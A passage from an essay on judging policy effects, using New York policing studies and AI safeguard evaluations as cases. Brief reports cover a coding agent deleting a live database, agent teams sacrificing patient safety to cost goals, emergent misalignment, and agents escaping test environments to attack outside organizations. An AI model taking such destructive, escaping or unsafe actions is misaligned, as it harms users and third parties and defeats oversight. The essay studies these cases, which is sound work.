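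### An outcome the policy should not affect

Analysts can check for rival causes even when they cannot list them all. They pick an outcome that the rival causes would have changed but the policy could not have, and see whether it changed too. Epidemiologists call it a negative control outcome.

A study of flu vaccine shows why it helps to compare groups before a treatment could have had much effect. Jackson, Jackson and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, followed more than 70,000 people aged 65 and over. During the flu season, vaccinated people died at 0.56 times the rate of unvaccinated people, which suggests the vaccine was very effective. But before the season began, when there was hardly any flu to protect against, they died at only 0.39 times the rate. The vaccine could not have caused that difference. People who were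 already frail or dying had been less likely to get vaccinated.

A suitable control for a filter that applies only to conversations about suicide might be the same model's rate of bad medication advice over the same months. If harmful answers about suicide fall by 50 percent and bad medication advice falls by 45 percent, most of the improvement probably came from a better model. If the rate of bad medication advice stays the same, general progress becomes a weaker explanation. Zimring's figures allow a rough version of this check for New York. A booming local economy should have reduced larceny at least as much as robbery, but New York's advantage in larceny was only 2 points. Larceny is not a true control, though, because the police can affect it too.

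The check works only if the control responds to the same rival causes and the policy does not affect the control. A wave of publicity about suicide would not change how people ask about their prescriptions, so the check would not account for it. Training a model to respond carefully to people in distress may well make it more careful about medication too, and the check would then wrongly attribute part of the training's benefit to general progress.

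### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed a way to ask how strong an unmeasured confounder must be to explain a result away. Their measure, the E-value, starts from the risk ratio RR, which is the higher rate divided by the lower one:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the share of harmful chatbot responses about self-harm fell from 60 to 33 percent, about 0.56 of its old level. The risk ratio is 1 divided by 0.56, or about 1.8. The E-value is 1.8 plus the square root of 1.8 × 0.8, or about 3.

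A hidden cause could therefore account for the whole fall if it was three times as common in 2024 as in 2025 and harmful responses were three times as common when it was present. For example, suppose harmful responses are three times as common in difficult conversations as in easy ones. If every conversation had been difficult in 2024 and only a third of them in 2025, the rate would have fallen by a factor of exactly 1.8 with no change in the chatbots. If both ratios were two instead of three, the hidden cause could have lowered the rate by a factor of at most 1.33, and other causes would still have to explain a fall of about 26 percent.

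The two links need not be equally strong. If one is stronger than 3, the other can be weaker, down to a minimum of 1.8. This matters a great deal for AI because a new model that replaces the old one on the day a safeguard starts is linked to the safeguard as strongly as possible. Such a model would only need to reduce harmful responses by a factor of 1.8 on its own to explain the entire result, which is plausible for GPT-5. An E-value of 3 therefore makes the result look more robust than it is against the most obvious alternative explanation.

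The formula also doesn't measure how likely a strong confounder is, and it ignores errors in the data. Trout and colleagues' 80.4 percent fall in incidents relative to use gives a risk ratio of 5.1 and an E-value of nearly 10. By this measure it is much better evidence than the self-harm estimate, but a drop in the share of incidents that get reported could account for all of it. The flu study's ratio of 0.56 also has an E-value of about 3, and the poor health of the unvaccinated turned out to be a strong enough confounder to explain it.

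## Tests that vary or withdraw the policy

Researchers can look for, or create, a policy change unrelated to hidden causes, instead of calculating how strong those causes would have to be. Officials usually adopt a policy when a problem is at its worst, so the problem may ease afterward through mean reversion even if the policy does nothing. A court that ends the policy on constitutional grounds is not reacting to the crime rate, so other influences on crime should continue much as before. A ruling may also end one part of a bundle of policies and leave the rest in place.

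Policies applied unevenly help for a similar reason. Suppose police stop far more people in one neighborhood than in another with the same amount of crime, and then the stops end in both. The first neighborhood loses more stops, so if stops deter crime, crime should rise more there.

Withdrawing a policy can be a misleading test if the policy's effects last. If police close an open-air drug market and the dealers move indoors for good, crime will stay low when the police leave. The policy will then seem to have achieved nothing, although it worked. A withdrawal of a few weeks is especially weak evidence, because offenders may take longer to notice it.

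### The end of stop-and-frisk

Pedestrian stops by New York police fell from about 547,000 a year between 2006 and 2011 to about 19,000 a year between 2014 and 2019. The decline followed a federal lawsuit, *Floyd v. City of New York*. Stops began to fall in April 2012, when the court agreed to hear expert testimony that most stops uncovered no wrongdoing and that police stopped Black and Hispanic residents at disproportionate rates. The court ruled against the city in August 2013.

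Recorded crime stayed roughly flat for a few years and then fell slightly. This counts against the view that the stops were holding crime down, but some other cause could have been lowering crime at the same time. Tebes and Fagan (2022), in *Stopped by the Police*, therefore compared neighborhoods. They used data from 2006 to early 2008 to predict how many stops each of 2,058 census tracts (areas of about four blocks by four) should have had, given its crime. The half of the tracts with more stops than predicted became the treatment group.

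In the four years before the reform, police made 93 stops per square mile per week in the treatment group and 51 in the comparison group, and crime moved in parallel in the two groups. Stops then fell to very low levels in both, so the drop was larger in the treatment group by about 44 stops per square mile per week.

Serious crime (felonies and violent misdemeanors) did not rise more in the treatment group. The estimated difference over five years was a fall of 0.4 percent, with a 95 percent range from a fall of 2.4 percent to a rise of 1.5 percent. This range rules out all but a very small benefit from the extra stops. The estimate for shootings is less precise, with a range from a fall of about 9 percent to a rise of about 14 percent. Someone who values stops mainly for keeping guns off the street could therefore fairly object that the study does not rule out a worthwhile effect.

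The narrow range for serious crime also depends on the assumption that trends in the two groups would have stayed parallel. When Tebes and Fagan allowed the trends to diverge slightly each year, they could no longer rule out an increase of 3 serious crimes per square mile per week by the third year. The earlier average was about 23.

Changes in reporting probably don't explain the result. Residents who have fewer hostile encounters with police would probably report more crime, which would make the reform look worse. The results were also similar for murder and for thefts of cars and expensive goods, crimes that usually get reported anyway. Lasting effects of the stops are hard to rule out completely, but five years is a long time to keep up a habit of leaving one's gun at home, especially for teenagers who were children when the stops ended.

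A more serious limitation is that both groups of tracts had many stops before the reform. The comparison shows only what the additional stops achieved in the more heavily policed tracts, but the first 50 stops a week might have mattered more. It would also miss any citywide deterrence. The flat citywide trend counts against both possibilities, though it is weaker evidence than the tract comparison. Fagan was also not a neutral observer, since the court had agreed to hear his testimony.

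### Extra officers and extra stops

The reform cut stops but did not change where officers were deployed. The police kept sending extra patrols to high-crime areas until July 2015 under Operation Impact, a program that began in 2003. Its first phase sent about 1,500 new officers, two-thirds of that year's academy graduates, to 24 "impact zones". Their superiors encouraged them to stop people and enforce the laws against minor offenses there.

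MacDonald, Fagan and Geller (2016), in *The Effects of Local Police Surges on Crime and Arrests*, followed 8,091 small census areas every month from 2004 to 2012. They compared areas that became impact zones with others in the same precinct and month, and estimated that the program reduced reported crime by 12 percent. The estimate fell to 10 percent when they allowed for unusual crime levels in the two months before a zone began, so mean reversion probably accounted for a little of the first figure. Adjacent areas had 7 percent less crime overall, though about 5 percent more robberies, so most crime did not simply move there.

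Officers had to record their reasons for each stop, which allowed MacDonald and colleagues to separate two kinds. Some stops followed signs of an actual crime, such as watching a potential victim or apparently selling drugs. Others rested only on general suspicion, such as a "furtive movement" or a bulge in someone's clothing. Additional stops based on general suspicion had no consistent relationship with crime. Additional stops based on signs of a crime were associated with less crime, but the effect was tiny. Preventing about three crimes in an area would have taken 100 of these stops a month, and the average area in an impact zone had four such stops a month.

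The estimate of 10 or 12 percent for the whole program is less secure than it looks. The main equation has no term for each area's usual level of crime, which a difference-in-differences analysis normally includes. When MacDonald and colleagues added this term and smoother local trends as a check, the effects shrank substantially and the reduction in total crime was no longer statistically significant, though robbery, assault and burglary still fell. MacDonald and colleagues prefer their original model because neighboring areas joined the program together, but the check deserves at least as much weight.

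Tebes and Fagan also examined the impact zones, using a different method. Stops and the number of officers making them both rose by about 35 percent, and by the third year serious crime was 8 percent lower than they estimate it would otherwise have been. They concede that mean reversion may have inflated this figure. Adding officers and stops together seems to have reduced crime, while removing the stops and keeping the officers did not raise it. This suggests that the reduction came mostly from the officers' presence, which fits Zimring's grading of hot spots above aggressive stops. However, Fagan worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

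A small change in procedure would have made Operation Impact far easier to evaluate. About every six months, local commanders nominated areas and the police commissioner chose among them. If he had chosen at random among areas with similar crime, the areas not chosen would have been a fair comparison group, and the program would have needed no extra officers.

### The police slowdown of 2014 and 2015

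In December 2014 a gunman murdered two New York police officers. Many officers also felt that Mayor Bill de Blasio did not support them, and for about seven weeks they sharply reduced their enforcement of minor offenses. Criminal summonses fell by half. *Evidence that curtailing proactive policing can reduce major crime* (Sullivan and O'Keeffe, 2017) found that complaints of major crimes also fell, by about 6 percent, and concluded that aggressive enforcement of minor laws provokes serious crime.

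The slowdown is useful as a withdrawal test because it was caused by a murder and a political quarrel, not by a change in the crime rate. But it happened all over the city, and Sullivan and O'Keeffe had no comparison city. They compared the change in crime from one winter to the next with the change over the rest of the year. Chalfin, Mitre-Becerril and Williams (2024), in *Does Proactive Policing Really Increase Major Crime?*, object that this "purports to be" a difference-in-differences analysis but isn't one. The comparison doesn't show how much crime there would have been that winter if the police had worked normally.

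In a 2021 draft, Chalfin and colleagues applied the same method to 11 other pairs of years between 2007 and 2019, none of which included a slowdown. Six of them showed a statistically significant change in major crime, so the method is useless as a test of significance. Chalfin and colleagues put the true p-value for the slowdown at 0.55. That is a little harsh, because the estimate for the slowdown was the second largest of the 12, but a result ranked that high would still turn up by chance about one time in six, so the evidence is weak either way.

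They also found a correlation close to zero between the size of a precinct's slowdown and its change in major crime, even though summonses fell by 80 percent in some precincts and by only 20 to 25 percent in others. The precinct with the largest slowdown, in the Bronx, had one of the largest increases in crime. Indoor crime, which patrols can do little about, accounted for more of the citywide decline than outdoor crime. Seven weeks of data from a single precinct are noisy, so a small effect could have been missed, but nothing in the pattern suggests that writing summonses caused crime.

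Sullivan and O'Keeffe made the same mistake as the champions of broken windows policing but reached the opposite conclusion. Giuliani's supporters credited enforcement with reducing crime because New York's crime fell as enforcement rose. When crime there also fell during a reduction in enforcement, Sullivan and O'Keeffe blamed enforcement for crime. In *Good Cop, Bad Cop*, an article in the University of Pennsylvania magazine Omnia, Chalfin says that "no one should be drawing causal inferences from a pre-post comparison".

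Chicago had a similar slowdown starting in late 2015, after the city released a video of a police officer killing a teenager, Laquan McDonald, and a legal settlement made street stops more work to record. A large increase in gun violence followed. Other things were probably changing in both cities, since timing alone would imply that less policing reduces crime in New York but increases it in Chicago.

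### Experiments on disorder

None of these tests involved random assignment. Harcourt and Ludwig looked for a better test of broken windows theory in Moving to Opportunity, a federal housing experiment that began in 1994. A lottery assigned about 4,600 poor families in public housing in five cities, including New York, to three groups. One group received vouchers for use only in neighborhoods with low poverty, another received vouchers for use anywhere, and the third received no voucher.

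The lottery made the groups alike at the start, and families in the first two ended up in less disorderly places. If disorder makes people more likely to commit crimes, these families should have had fewer arrests than the third group. About five years later, people in the third group averaged 1.12 arrests, and those with restricted vouchers averaged 0.03 more, a difference well within the margin of error. Many families never used their vouchers. For those who moved, the estimated effect ranges from about 15 percent fewer arrests to about 27 percent more.

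In four of the five cities, males in the restricted-voucher group initially had fewer arrests for violent crime, but the difference later disappeared. Researchers who stopped tracking them after a year or two might have concluded that the vouchers worked.

The experiment is a limited test of the theory. Families moved to richer areas as well as more orderly ones, and Harcourt and Ludwig accept that having wealthier neighbors might have increased crime and offset a benefit from less disorder. Reports of litter, graffiti and abandoned buildings also fell by only 10 to 15 percent. More basically, the experiment followed people, while Wilson and Kelling's article was about places. They argued that disorder emboldens offenders and attracts them from elsewhere. So repairing the windows on a street could make it safer even if moving there would not lead anyone to commit fewer crimes. The experiment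 is better evidence against the idea that disorder shapes a person's character, and it did not test a police tactic.

Evaluations of police programs address the question more directly. The 2024 review by Braga and colleagues includes 59 tests of policing aimed at disorder, 12 of them randomized. They could calculate an effect for 54 of the tests, which they measured as the logarithm of a ratio between the change in crime in the comparison area and the change in the treated area.

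| Tests | Log ratio | Reduction in crime |
|---|---|---|
| All 54 | 0.233 | 21% |
| 11 randomized | 0.206 | 19% |
| 35 of community problem-solving | 0.286 | 25% |
| 19 of aggressive order maintenance | 0.090 | 9%, not significant |

These percentages are smaller than the ones in the review, which gives 26 percent for all tests and 33 percent for community problem-solving. A log ratio of 0.233 corresponds to a ratio of 1.26, so crime in the comparison areas ended up 26 percent higher relative to the treated areas. That makes crime in the treated areas 21 percent lower. (By the review's conversion, a sufficiently good program could reduce crime by more than 100 percent.)

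Community problem-solving means working with residents and property owners to fix whatever produces disorder at a place, while aggressive order maintenance relies on arrests, summonses and stops. Location partly explains the difference in their results. Most tests of problem-solving concerned hot spots, where police programs tend to do best, while 15 of the 19 tests of aggressive enforcement covered larger areas. Among tests in larger areas, crime fell by 15 percent with problem-solving and 9 percent with aggressive enforcement. The range for aggressive enforcement runs from an 8 percent increase in crime to a 23 percent reduction, so the review does not establish whether it works.

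### What AI developers can repeat

AI developers can come close to rerunning the same events under a different policy, which a city cannot do with policing. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) describes 959 saved moments at which one AI agent (a system that takes actions through software tools) had just prepared a message for another. The researchers continued each moment in five ways, including delivering the message, hiding it and replacing it with neutral text of the same length, while keeping everything before that point identical. They compared each safeguard with a fresh rerun of the original instead of an old result, so that later changes in the model's service could not affect the comparison.

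In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed real incidents with and without the reported cause. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, and reports blamed the use of that same database for development work. Wang and colleagues built an offline copy of this setup and a second copy that differed only in having a temporary database for tests. Current models wiped the data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions with the temporary one. Across 108 such reconstructions, five models made the reported mistake in 18 to 33 percent of sessions when the blamed cause was present and in at most 1 percent when it was absent.

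The same method can test a safeguard. After each tool's output, Wang and colleagues added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence. Harm fell for all five models, to 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, harm still occurred in 83 to 98 percent of sessions. Those high rates suggest that the test used situations in which the models nearly always failed, so mean reversion could normally explain some of the drop. The neutral note controls for that because it was tested in the same situations, and it also shows that extra text alone did not help.

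Developers can also train two versions of a model, one without a particular safety measure. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies how a model that learns incorrect answers in one narrow area starts to misbehave in unrelated ones. The researchers repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It became misaligned about as much as the ordinary version, so safety training gave no meaningful protection against this problem. The versions were not perfectly matched, since the developers had also trained the unprotected one to answer every request. Even so, nobody could have made this comparison from incident rates, because the public used only the version with safety training.

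### Who is responsible in a team of AI agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested several safety policies for groups of agents, one policy at a time. In one task, agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, because catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each, an average of at least $1,080 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between cost and safety, which the researchers measured as the share of sepsis cases the software caught.

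The researchers gave the task to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. Every agent in a run used the same Claude model, and they made about 30 runs for each combination of model and arrangement. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 1 to 5 points with two weaker models.

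The researchers then tried reorganizing the team with a group chat, several kinds of code review, reviews that focused on safety, and an instruction that made every coder personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, helped more. Having the manager write a safety document helped modestly, and combining the document with the lead worked best.

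| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Extra cases after adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Group chat | 13 points (not significant) | 3 points |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Lead and document | 32 points | 12 points |

In the last column, Srinivasan and colleagues try to explain the results. They suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete system, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Once they adjusted for these three behaviors, most of the advantage of a single agent or a safety lead disappeared. The document's advantage hardly changed, so it probably worked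 differently, by making agents more cautious in their own parts of the work.

The first column is stronger evidence than the second. The researchers decided which teams had a safety lead, but the agents decided whether to test the software, so runs with more testing may have differed in other ways. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome. In a second task, which was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

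The second task also shows that a result from one task can carry over poorly to another. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on sepsis and the smallest, 3 points, on the recommender. All the models came from Anthropic, which employs two of the researchers. The gains in safety also required more spending, since no software could catch more sepsis cases without it.

The researchers avoided the problem of bundled policies by testing these measures separately. A developer that introduced code review, a group chat and a safety lead in one update would see safety improve, but might credit the reviews even if another measure was responsible.

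### Holding a safeguard back from some users

The equivalent test with real users is to give a new safeguard to a random group first and to everyone else later. A developer could also randomize the order in which countries or products receive it, as the police commissioner could have done with his impact zones. With random assignment, mean reversion affects the early and late groups equally.

There seem to be no published trials of this kind for a chatbot safeguard. The nearest example, *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), tested whether chatbots could improve people's behavior. The researchers recruited people who had posted toxic comments on Reddit and randomly assigned some to talk with a chatbot designed to discourage such comments. Over the following month, this group did not differ significantly from the control group on any measure, including the toxicity of their comments. Without a control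 group, the researchers could easily have mistaken mean reversion for success.

Such trials should assign each user to one group for the whole test rather than switch the safeguard on and off. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), researchers replaced a chatbot's worrying reply in simulated conversations with a safer one and let both versions continue. The chatbot's later replies were safer in the altered version, and the difference had not significantly faded after five more exchanges. If a developer turned a filter off halfway through a conversation, the safer replies in the first half would still make the second half safer, and the filter would look less useful than it was.

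Trials need very large samples to detect an effect on rare harms. The table gives the number of conversations each group needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. It assumes that conversations are independent. A real trial would need more, because the same people return many times.

| Harmful events without the safeguard | To detect a halving | To detect a 10 percent reduction |
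|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 conversations | 47,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million | 150 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 1.5 billion |

Small tests can be falsely reassuring for the same reason. As Wang and colleagues point out, a model that causes no harm in 15 sessions could still have a true harm rate of about 20 percent.

The same arithmetic raises **an ethical problem**. A trial can detect a halving only if about 47 harmful events occur in the group without the safeguard, however rare such events are. The safeguard would have prevented about 23 of them, so a developer can estimate the avoidable harm before starting the trial. If the events are wrong answers about tax, that harm is small compared with the value of knowing whether the safeguard works. If they are suicides, no developer should run the trial. The developer could instead count a less serious outcome,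 such as replies that fail to mention a crisis line, but fewer bad replies may not mean fewer deaths.

Withholding a safeguard is easier to defend when nobody knows whether it works, or when the developer cannot deliver it to everyone at once. Both groups in a trial can keep all existing protections, and the developer can agree beforehand to end the trial early if one group does clearly worse. The trial can also compare two versions of a safeguard, so that everyone gets one.

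The group without the safeguard may be better off. A filter that ends conversations about suicide might cut people off from the only help they were willing to seek. New York's stops were a safety policy too, and only one in 770 turned up an illegal gun. Tebes and Fagan estimate that when the stops ended, about 660 fewer students a year dropped out of high school. Nobody had measured that harm while the police were expanding the practice.

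### From tests to real use

A safeguard that works in a test may do less in ordinary use, where people ask different things and have more time to find ways around it. OpenAI tries to narrow this gap with Deployment Simulation, which takes real conversations and has an unreleased model rewrite the next reply. This gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. After the release, OpenAI repeats the measurement on actual conversations and compares the result with the prediction, according to The Decoder. A developer could test a new safeguard by replaying the same conversations with and without it, which would leave no user unprotected.

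OpenAI acknowledges that the method captures only problems above a certain frequency, so it will miss the rarest harms. The new model also rewrites only a single reply, so the replay cannot show how the user would have responded, or whether they would have rephrased a request that the model refused.

Agents that work for a long time are harder still to test in advance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI rightly paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests, improved the model's training, added monitoring of long tasks and gave users more control. If the model now fails less often, that alone will not show which of these changes helped, but OpenAI could still find out by replaying the failed tasks offline and removing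 one change at a time.

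## Why public credit and the evidence diverge

Most careful tests of New York's policing appeared years after the public had settled on an explanation. In April 1996, a few weeks after Bratton announced his resignation, Quinnipiac (1996) asked 741 registered voters in the city whether he or Giuliani was more responsible for the decrease in crime. Sixty percent chose Bratton and 18 percent chose Giuliani. Ten percent volunteered that both were responsible, and 7 percent that neither was.

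The pollsters did not offer the end of the crack epidemic or a national trend as answers, so the result probably overstates how sure voters were about the police. Murders had fallen by 40 percent between 1993 and 1995, but only 38 percent of voters thought the city was safer than two years earlier. Since 88 percent credited one or both men for a decrease, at least half of all voters did so without thinking the city had become safer.

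### From a magazine cover to common belief

Time had put Bratton on its cover that January. *One Good Apple*, the cover story by Pooley, opens at a CompStat meeting, where a precinct captain has to explain a rise in robberies. Pooley reported that crime had been "falling gently since 1989" for several other reasons, including fewer crack users and more prison beds. He also quoted Ray Kelly, Bratton's predecessor, who compared claiming credit for the decline to taking credit for an eclipse. But Pooley judged that crime had since dropped faster in New York than anywhere else in the country, and faster than any cultural or demographic trend could explain. A chart that ran with the article, however, showed larger drops in murder in some other cities. Between 1994 and 1995 murders fell by 25 percent in New York, 28 percent in San Antonio and 32 percent in Seattle, though Seattle had only 71 to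 begin with.

The publicity probably hastened Bratton's departure. According to a later article in Time, Giuliani's deputies took over Bratton's press operation and eventually fired half the staff, and Bratton announced his resignation two months after the cover appeared. Bowling lists Attorney General Janet Reno, Vice President Al Gore and President Bill Clinton among the others who claimed credit. Public arguments over which official deserves credit can strengthen the belief that an official was responsible for the decline.

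Kelling and Sousa's 2001 precinct study therefore confirmed a belief that was already at least five years old. Harcourt and Ludwig traced how the press received it. The study came out on December 19, and that day the New York Post ran an article by Kelling and Sousa, "Tough Cops Matter", and an editorial headed "It's the Cops, Stupid". Eight days later, on the day of Mayor Giuliani's farewell address, the Wall Street Journal praised the study for refuting his critics. But a Boston Globe editorial raised doubts that week, and in 2004 a National Research Council panel warned that data limitations put the results in question. Harcourt and Ludwig published their reanalysis in January 2006, just over four years after the study.

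The Post's editorial went well beyond the study's main estimate when it said the police had "produced the city's historic crime drop". If violent crime fell steadily at the rate Kelling and Sousa reported, the city had roughly 440,000 fewer violent crimes over the decade than it would have had at the 1989 level. Even taken at face value, their estimate of 60,000 prevented crimes explains about a seventh of that decline. Kelling and Sousa thought the estimate was a minimum and also gave CompStat some credit, but they did not estimate how much higher the true number was or how much CompStat contributed.

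Later evidence did little to change what officials said. In 2007, Giuliani was still on television crediting aggressive enforcement for the decline. That August, Harper's (2007) reported Zimring's view that between half and three-quarters of the drop "would have happened if Rudy Giuliani had never been born". In 2016, the city's Department of Investigation found no correlation between enforcement against minor offenses and a fall in felonies, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How much did Bill Bratton's policing change New York?* The police called the report "deeply flawed" and said it should have gone back to 1990. Their objection to the start date was fair, because a study that starts after most of the decline cannot explain it, but studies with longer records had not settled the question either.

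The popular belief is partly right. Zimring also thinks the police made a major contribution, but the evidence is weakest for the part of their work that became famous.

### What favored the police explanation

New Yorkers could see officers arresting fare dodgers and moving squeegee men away from intersections, but not that a young man had breathed in less lead as a toddler, or that a murder had not happened because a dealer had moved indoors. The new policing also visibly reduced panhandling and graffiti. These are much easier to reduce than murder, but it was natural to take cleaner streets as a sign that the same policy was reducing murder too.

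Broken windows policing also came with a good story. Wilson and Kelling based their 1982 article partly on a field study in which the psychologist Philip Zimbardo abandoned one car in New York and another in Palo Alto, California. People began stripping the New York car within ten minutes. The Palo Alto car sat untouched for more than a week, until Zimbardo hit it with a sledgehammer and passersby joined in. The study is weak evidence about murder, but it is easy to remember. In a 2017 NPR story carried by GBH, Harcourt attributes the theory's lasting appeal to its being "a simple story that people can latch onto". Levitt's long list of causes and percentages lacks that appeal and has no central figure for magazines to feature.

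Kelling came to regret some of the story's success. He told NPR that he was dismayed in the 1990s to read that new police chiefs were promising to implement broken windows "tomorrow", because officers needed long training to do it well. He accepted that broken windows policing might not have had a substantial effect on crime, but argued that order was worth having anyway. He also wondered whether to give up the metaphor.

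The officials who ran the policy also published the crime figures, with new figures from CompStat every week. In his farewell address, which CNN broadcast, Giuliani read out a newspaper report that the city had had nine murders in the previous week, three fewer than in the same week of 2000. His police commissioner credited CompStat. Weekly counts this small can easily differ by four or five by chance. Violence had risen earlier that month, and officials blamed the transfer of officers to duties related to the World Trade Center attack. They may well be right, and their explanation fits the theory that policing affects crime. But the policy will seem to work whatever happens to crime if officials can credit it for every fall and blame circumstances for every rise.

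Researchers take much longer, because they have to wait for records from after the policy began. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman told Pooley in 1996 that it would take time to determine the size of Bratton's effect. Harcourt and Ludwig lost further time because Kelling and Sousa would not share their data. Meanwhile, other cities had to decide what to do. Los Angeles hired Bratton in October 2002 on a promise of broken windows policing, more than three years before the reanalysis appeared.

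### What people believe about crime

Americans often think that crime is rising when it is falling. In November 2026, 46 percent told Gallup that there was more crime in the country than a year before, the lowest share since 2001 (Asher (2026), *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality*). Yet murders in the biggest cities had fallen by 15 percent in the first nine months of the year (Contreras (2026), *Murders plunge 15% in America's biggest cities*). The year before, violent crime and murder rates had fallen more than in any year since national tracking began in 1936, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the murder rate at 4.1 per 100,000 residents.

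Much of the improvement has little to do with crime. The share of Republicans who said that crime was rising fell from 90 percent in 2024, under Joe Biden, to 35 percent in 2026, under Donald Trump, while the share of Democrats who said so rose from 29 to 45 percent. The Marshall Project (2025) found that the Republican share had already dropped to just over half by October 2025. Crime was falling throughout, so Republicans' views became more accurate and Democrats' less so. Asher notes that in 27 of the last 32 years that Gallup asked, people in the president's party were less likely than those in the other party to say crime was rising.

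A study that Watford describes seems to contradict this, since party affiliation did not matter significantly after the researchers controlled for economic conditions and other factors. But the study also found that people were less likely to think crime was rising when the president's approval was higher. If party affects beliefs mainly through approval of the president, controlling for approval would hide the effect of party.

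People judge their own surroundings more favorably than places they know from the news. In October 2025, 49 percent of Americans called crime in the country extremely or very serious, while 12 percent said so of their own area, according to Gallup's *Exploring the Local Positivity Bias in Crime Perceptions*. The gap has averaged 43 points since 2000. Quinnipiac found a similar gap within New York in 1996, when 88 percent of voters called crime a big problem in the city and 42 percent said the same of their community.

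A city's reputation can therefore differ greatly from its crime record. Asher points out that five of the six cities Americans consider least safe are on course for their lowest murder rates in at least 60 years. By contrast, Saad (2026) reports in *Washington, D.C., New York Reach New Highs in Perceived Safety* that more Americans now rate New York as safe than at any time since 1990. Murders and shootings there have become rare, but total reported crime is about 45 percent above its 2017 to 2019 low, according to an analysis summarized in Vital City's *Historic Declines, Contested Borders*.

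### The homicide decline since 2022

The dispute over New York is now repeating nationally. Homicides in large US cities fell by about 15 percent in 2024 and 21 percent in 2025, according to Vital City. In January 2026, the White House's *Murder Rate Plunges to 125-Year Low* (2026) called the fall in murder a "direct result" of Trump's commitment to making the country safe. Trump then said at least ten times in 11 days that the crime rate was the lowest since 1900, according to a PolitiFact fact-check by Jacobson (2026). Jacobson rated the claim half true, because crime was at its lowest in decades but nobody could establish a 125-year record.

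The decline began before Trump returned to office in January 2025, as Reason (2026) points out. During the 2024 campaign, his team called the claim that violent crime was falling "a lie". Homicides fell by 21 percent in 2025. If the earlier trend had continued, they would have fallen by another 15 percent, so anything new that year accounts for at most six percentage points. But that trend is inferred from a single earlier year, which is weak evidence.

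The claims that compete with Trump's also have weaknesses. In Vital City, the researcher John Roman credits federal pandemic money, which paid for teachers, counselors and prevention workers. He reasons that a decline across so many cities and types of crime must have a national cause. That breadth makes a purely local cause unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the national cause was federal spending or something else, such as the end of the pandemic's disruptions.

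New York's police chief of department, Michael LiPetri, attributes the city's record low in shootings to foot patrols and other measures in small "violence reduction zones". But the city's homicides fell by 21 percent in 2025, the same as in large cities generally. A simple difference-in-differences estimate would put the effect of New York's police at zero, although it would miss any benefit from tactics that other cities also used.

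In October 2026 the Council on Criminal Justice, a research organization, held a two-day meeting at which four dozen scholars assessed nearly 50 possible causes of the homicide decline (Roberts, *What's Driving the Homicide Decline?*, 2026). In anonymous ratings, they favored several causes at once, according to the council's president (Gelb, *Homicides Are Down. Who Deserves Credit Is the Wrong Question*). They gave broad support to programs that work with the people at highest risk of shootings. They also gave high ratings to "focused deterrence", which combines threats of prosecution with offers of help, and saw contributions from proactive policing and the easing of pandemic disruption. They thought little of the policies that Trump credits, according to Reason's *A survey of crime experts deflates the 'Trump effect'* (2026).

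Anonymity probably made the ratings more honest, but they are informed opinions, not a new test. Experts still disagree about the 1990s after three decades of research, so their views on a decline still under way deserve less confidence. The council's list included causes that politicians rarely mention. Gelb names better trauma care, less drinking, new weight-loss drugs that may suppress impulses, and young people spending less time together in person. Few officials could plausibly claim credit for these, so few have much reason to bring them up.

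### Who gains from a story about AI safety

AI safety policies also have sponsors. A developer that can claim success can attract customers and argue against stricter rules. A regulator can use a falling incident rate to defend its law and its budget. Insurers can sell AI cover more easily if the risk looks manageable, but unlike a press office, they have a financial reason to be accurate, because an insurer that underestimates the risk will set its prices too low and lose money on claims.

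Critics can benefit when safety measures appear to have failed. Campaign groups need the public to see a problem, and lawyers for people harmed need to show that a company's safeguards did not work. But critics and developers can also have the opposite incentives. A group that campaigned for a safety law may want to show that it worked, and a developer may emphasize the dangers of a new model because they make it sound powerful.

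Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of harmful chatbot responses about self-harm rose by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their share of the relevant conversations fell by almost half. A critic can accurately cite the rise, and a developer the fall. The total better measures how much harm people suffered and the share better measures how safe a conversation was, but neither measures what a safeguard achieved.

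More disclosure can also make a safer system look worse. Suppose one developer has 100 harmful events in a year, finds half of them and publishes all 50 that it finds. A rival has 300, looks less hard and publishes 30. The first developer is three times as safe but appears to have the worse record. It may also attract more attention from regulators. An entry from December 2026 in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the European Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic after both had reported that their agents escaped from test environments and attacked outside organizations. An investigation of such serious events is reasonable. But if companies expect one only when they report, some will report less, much as a precinct commander in the Bronx told his officers to make assault arrests only when the victim had broken bones. (Assaults in his precinct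 then plummeted, Pooley reports.)

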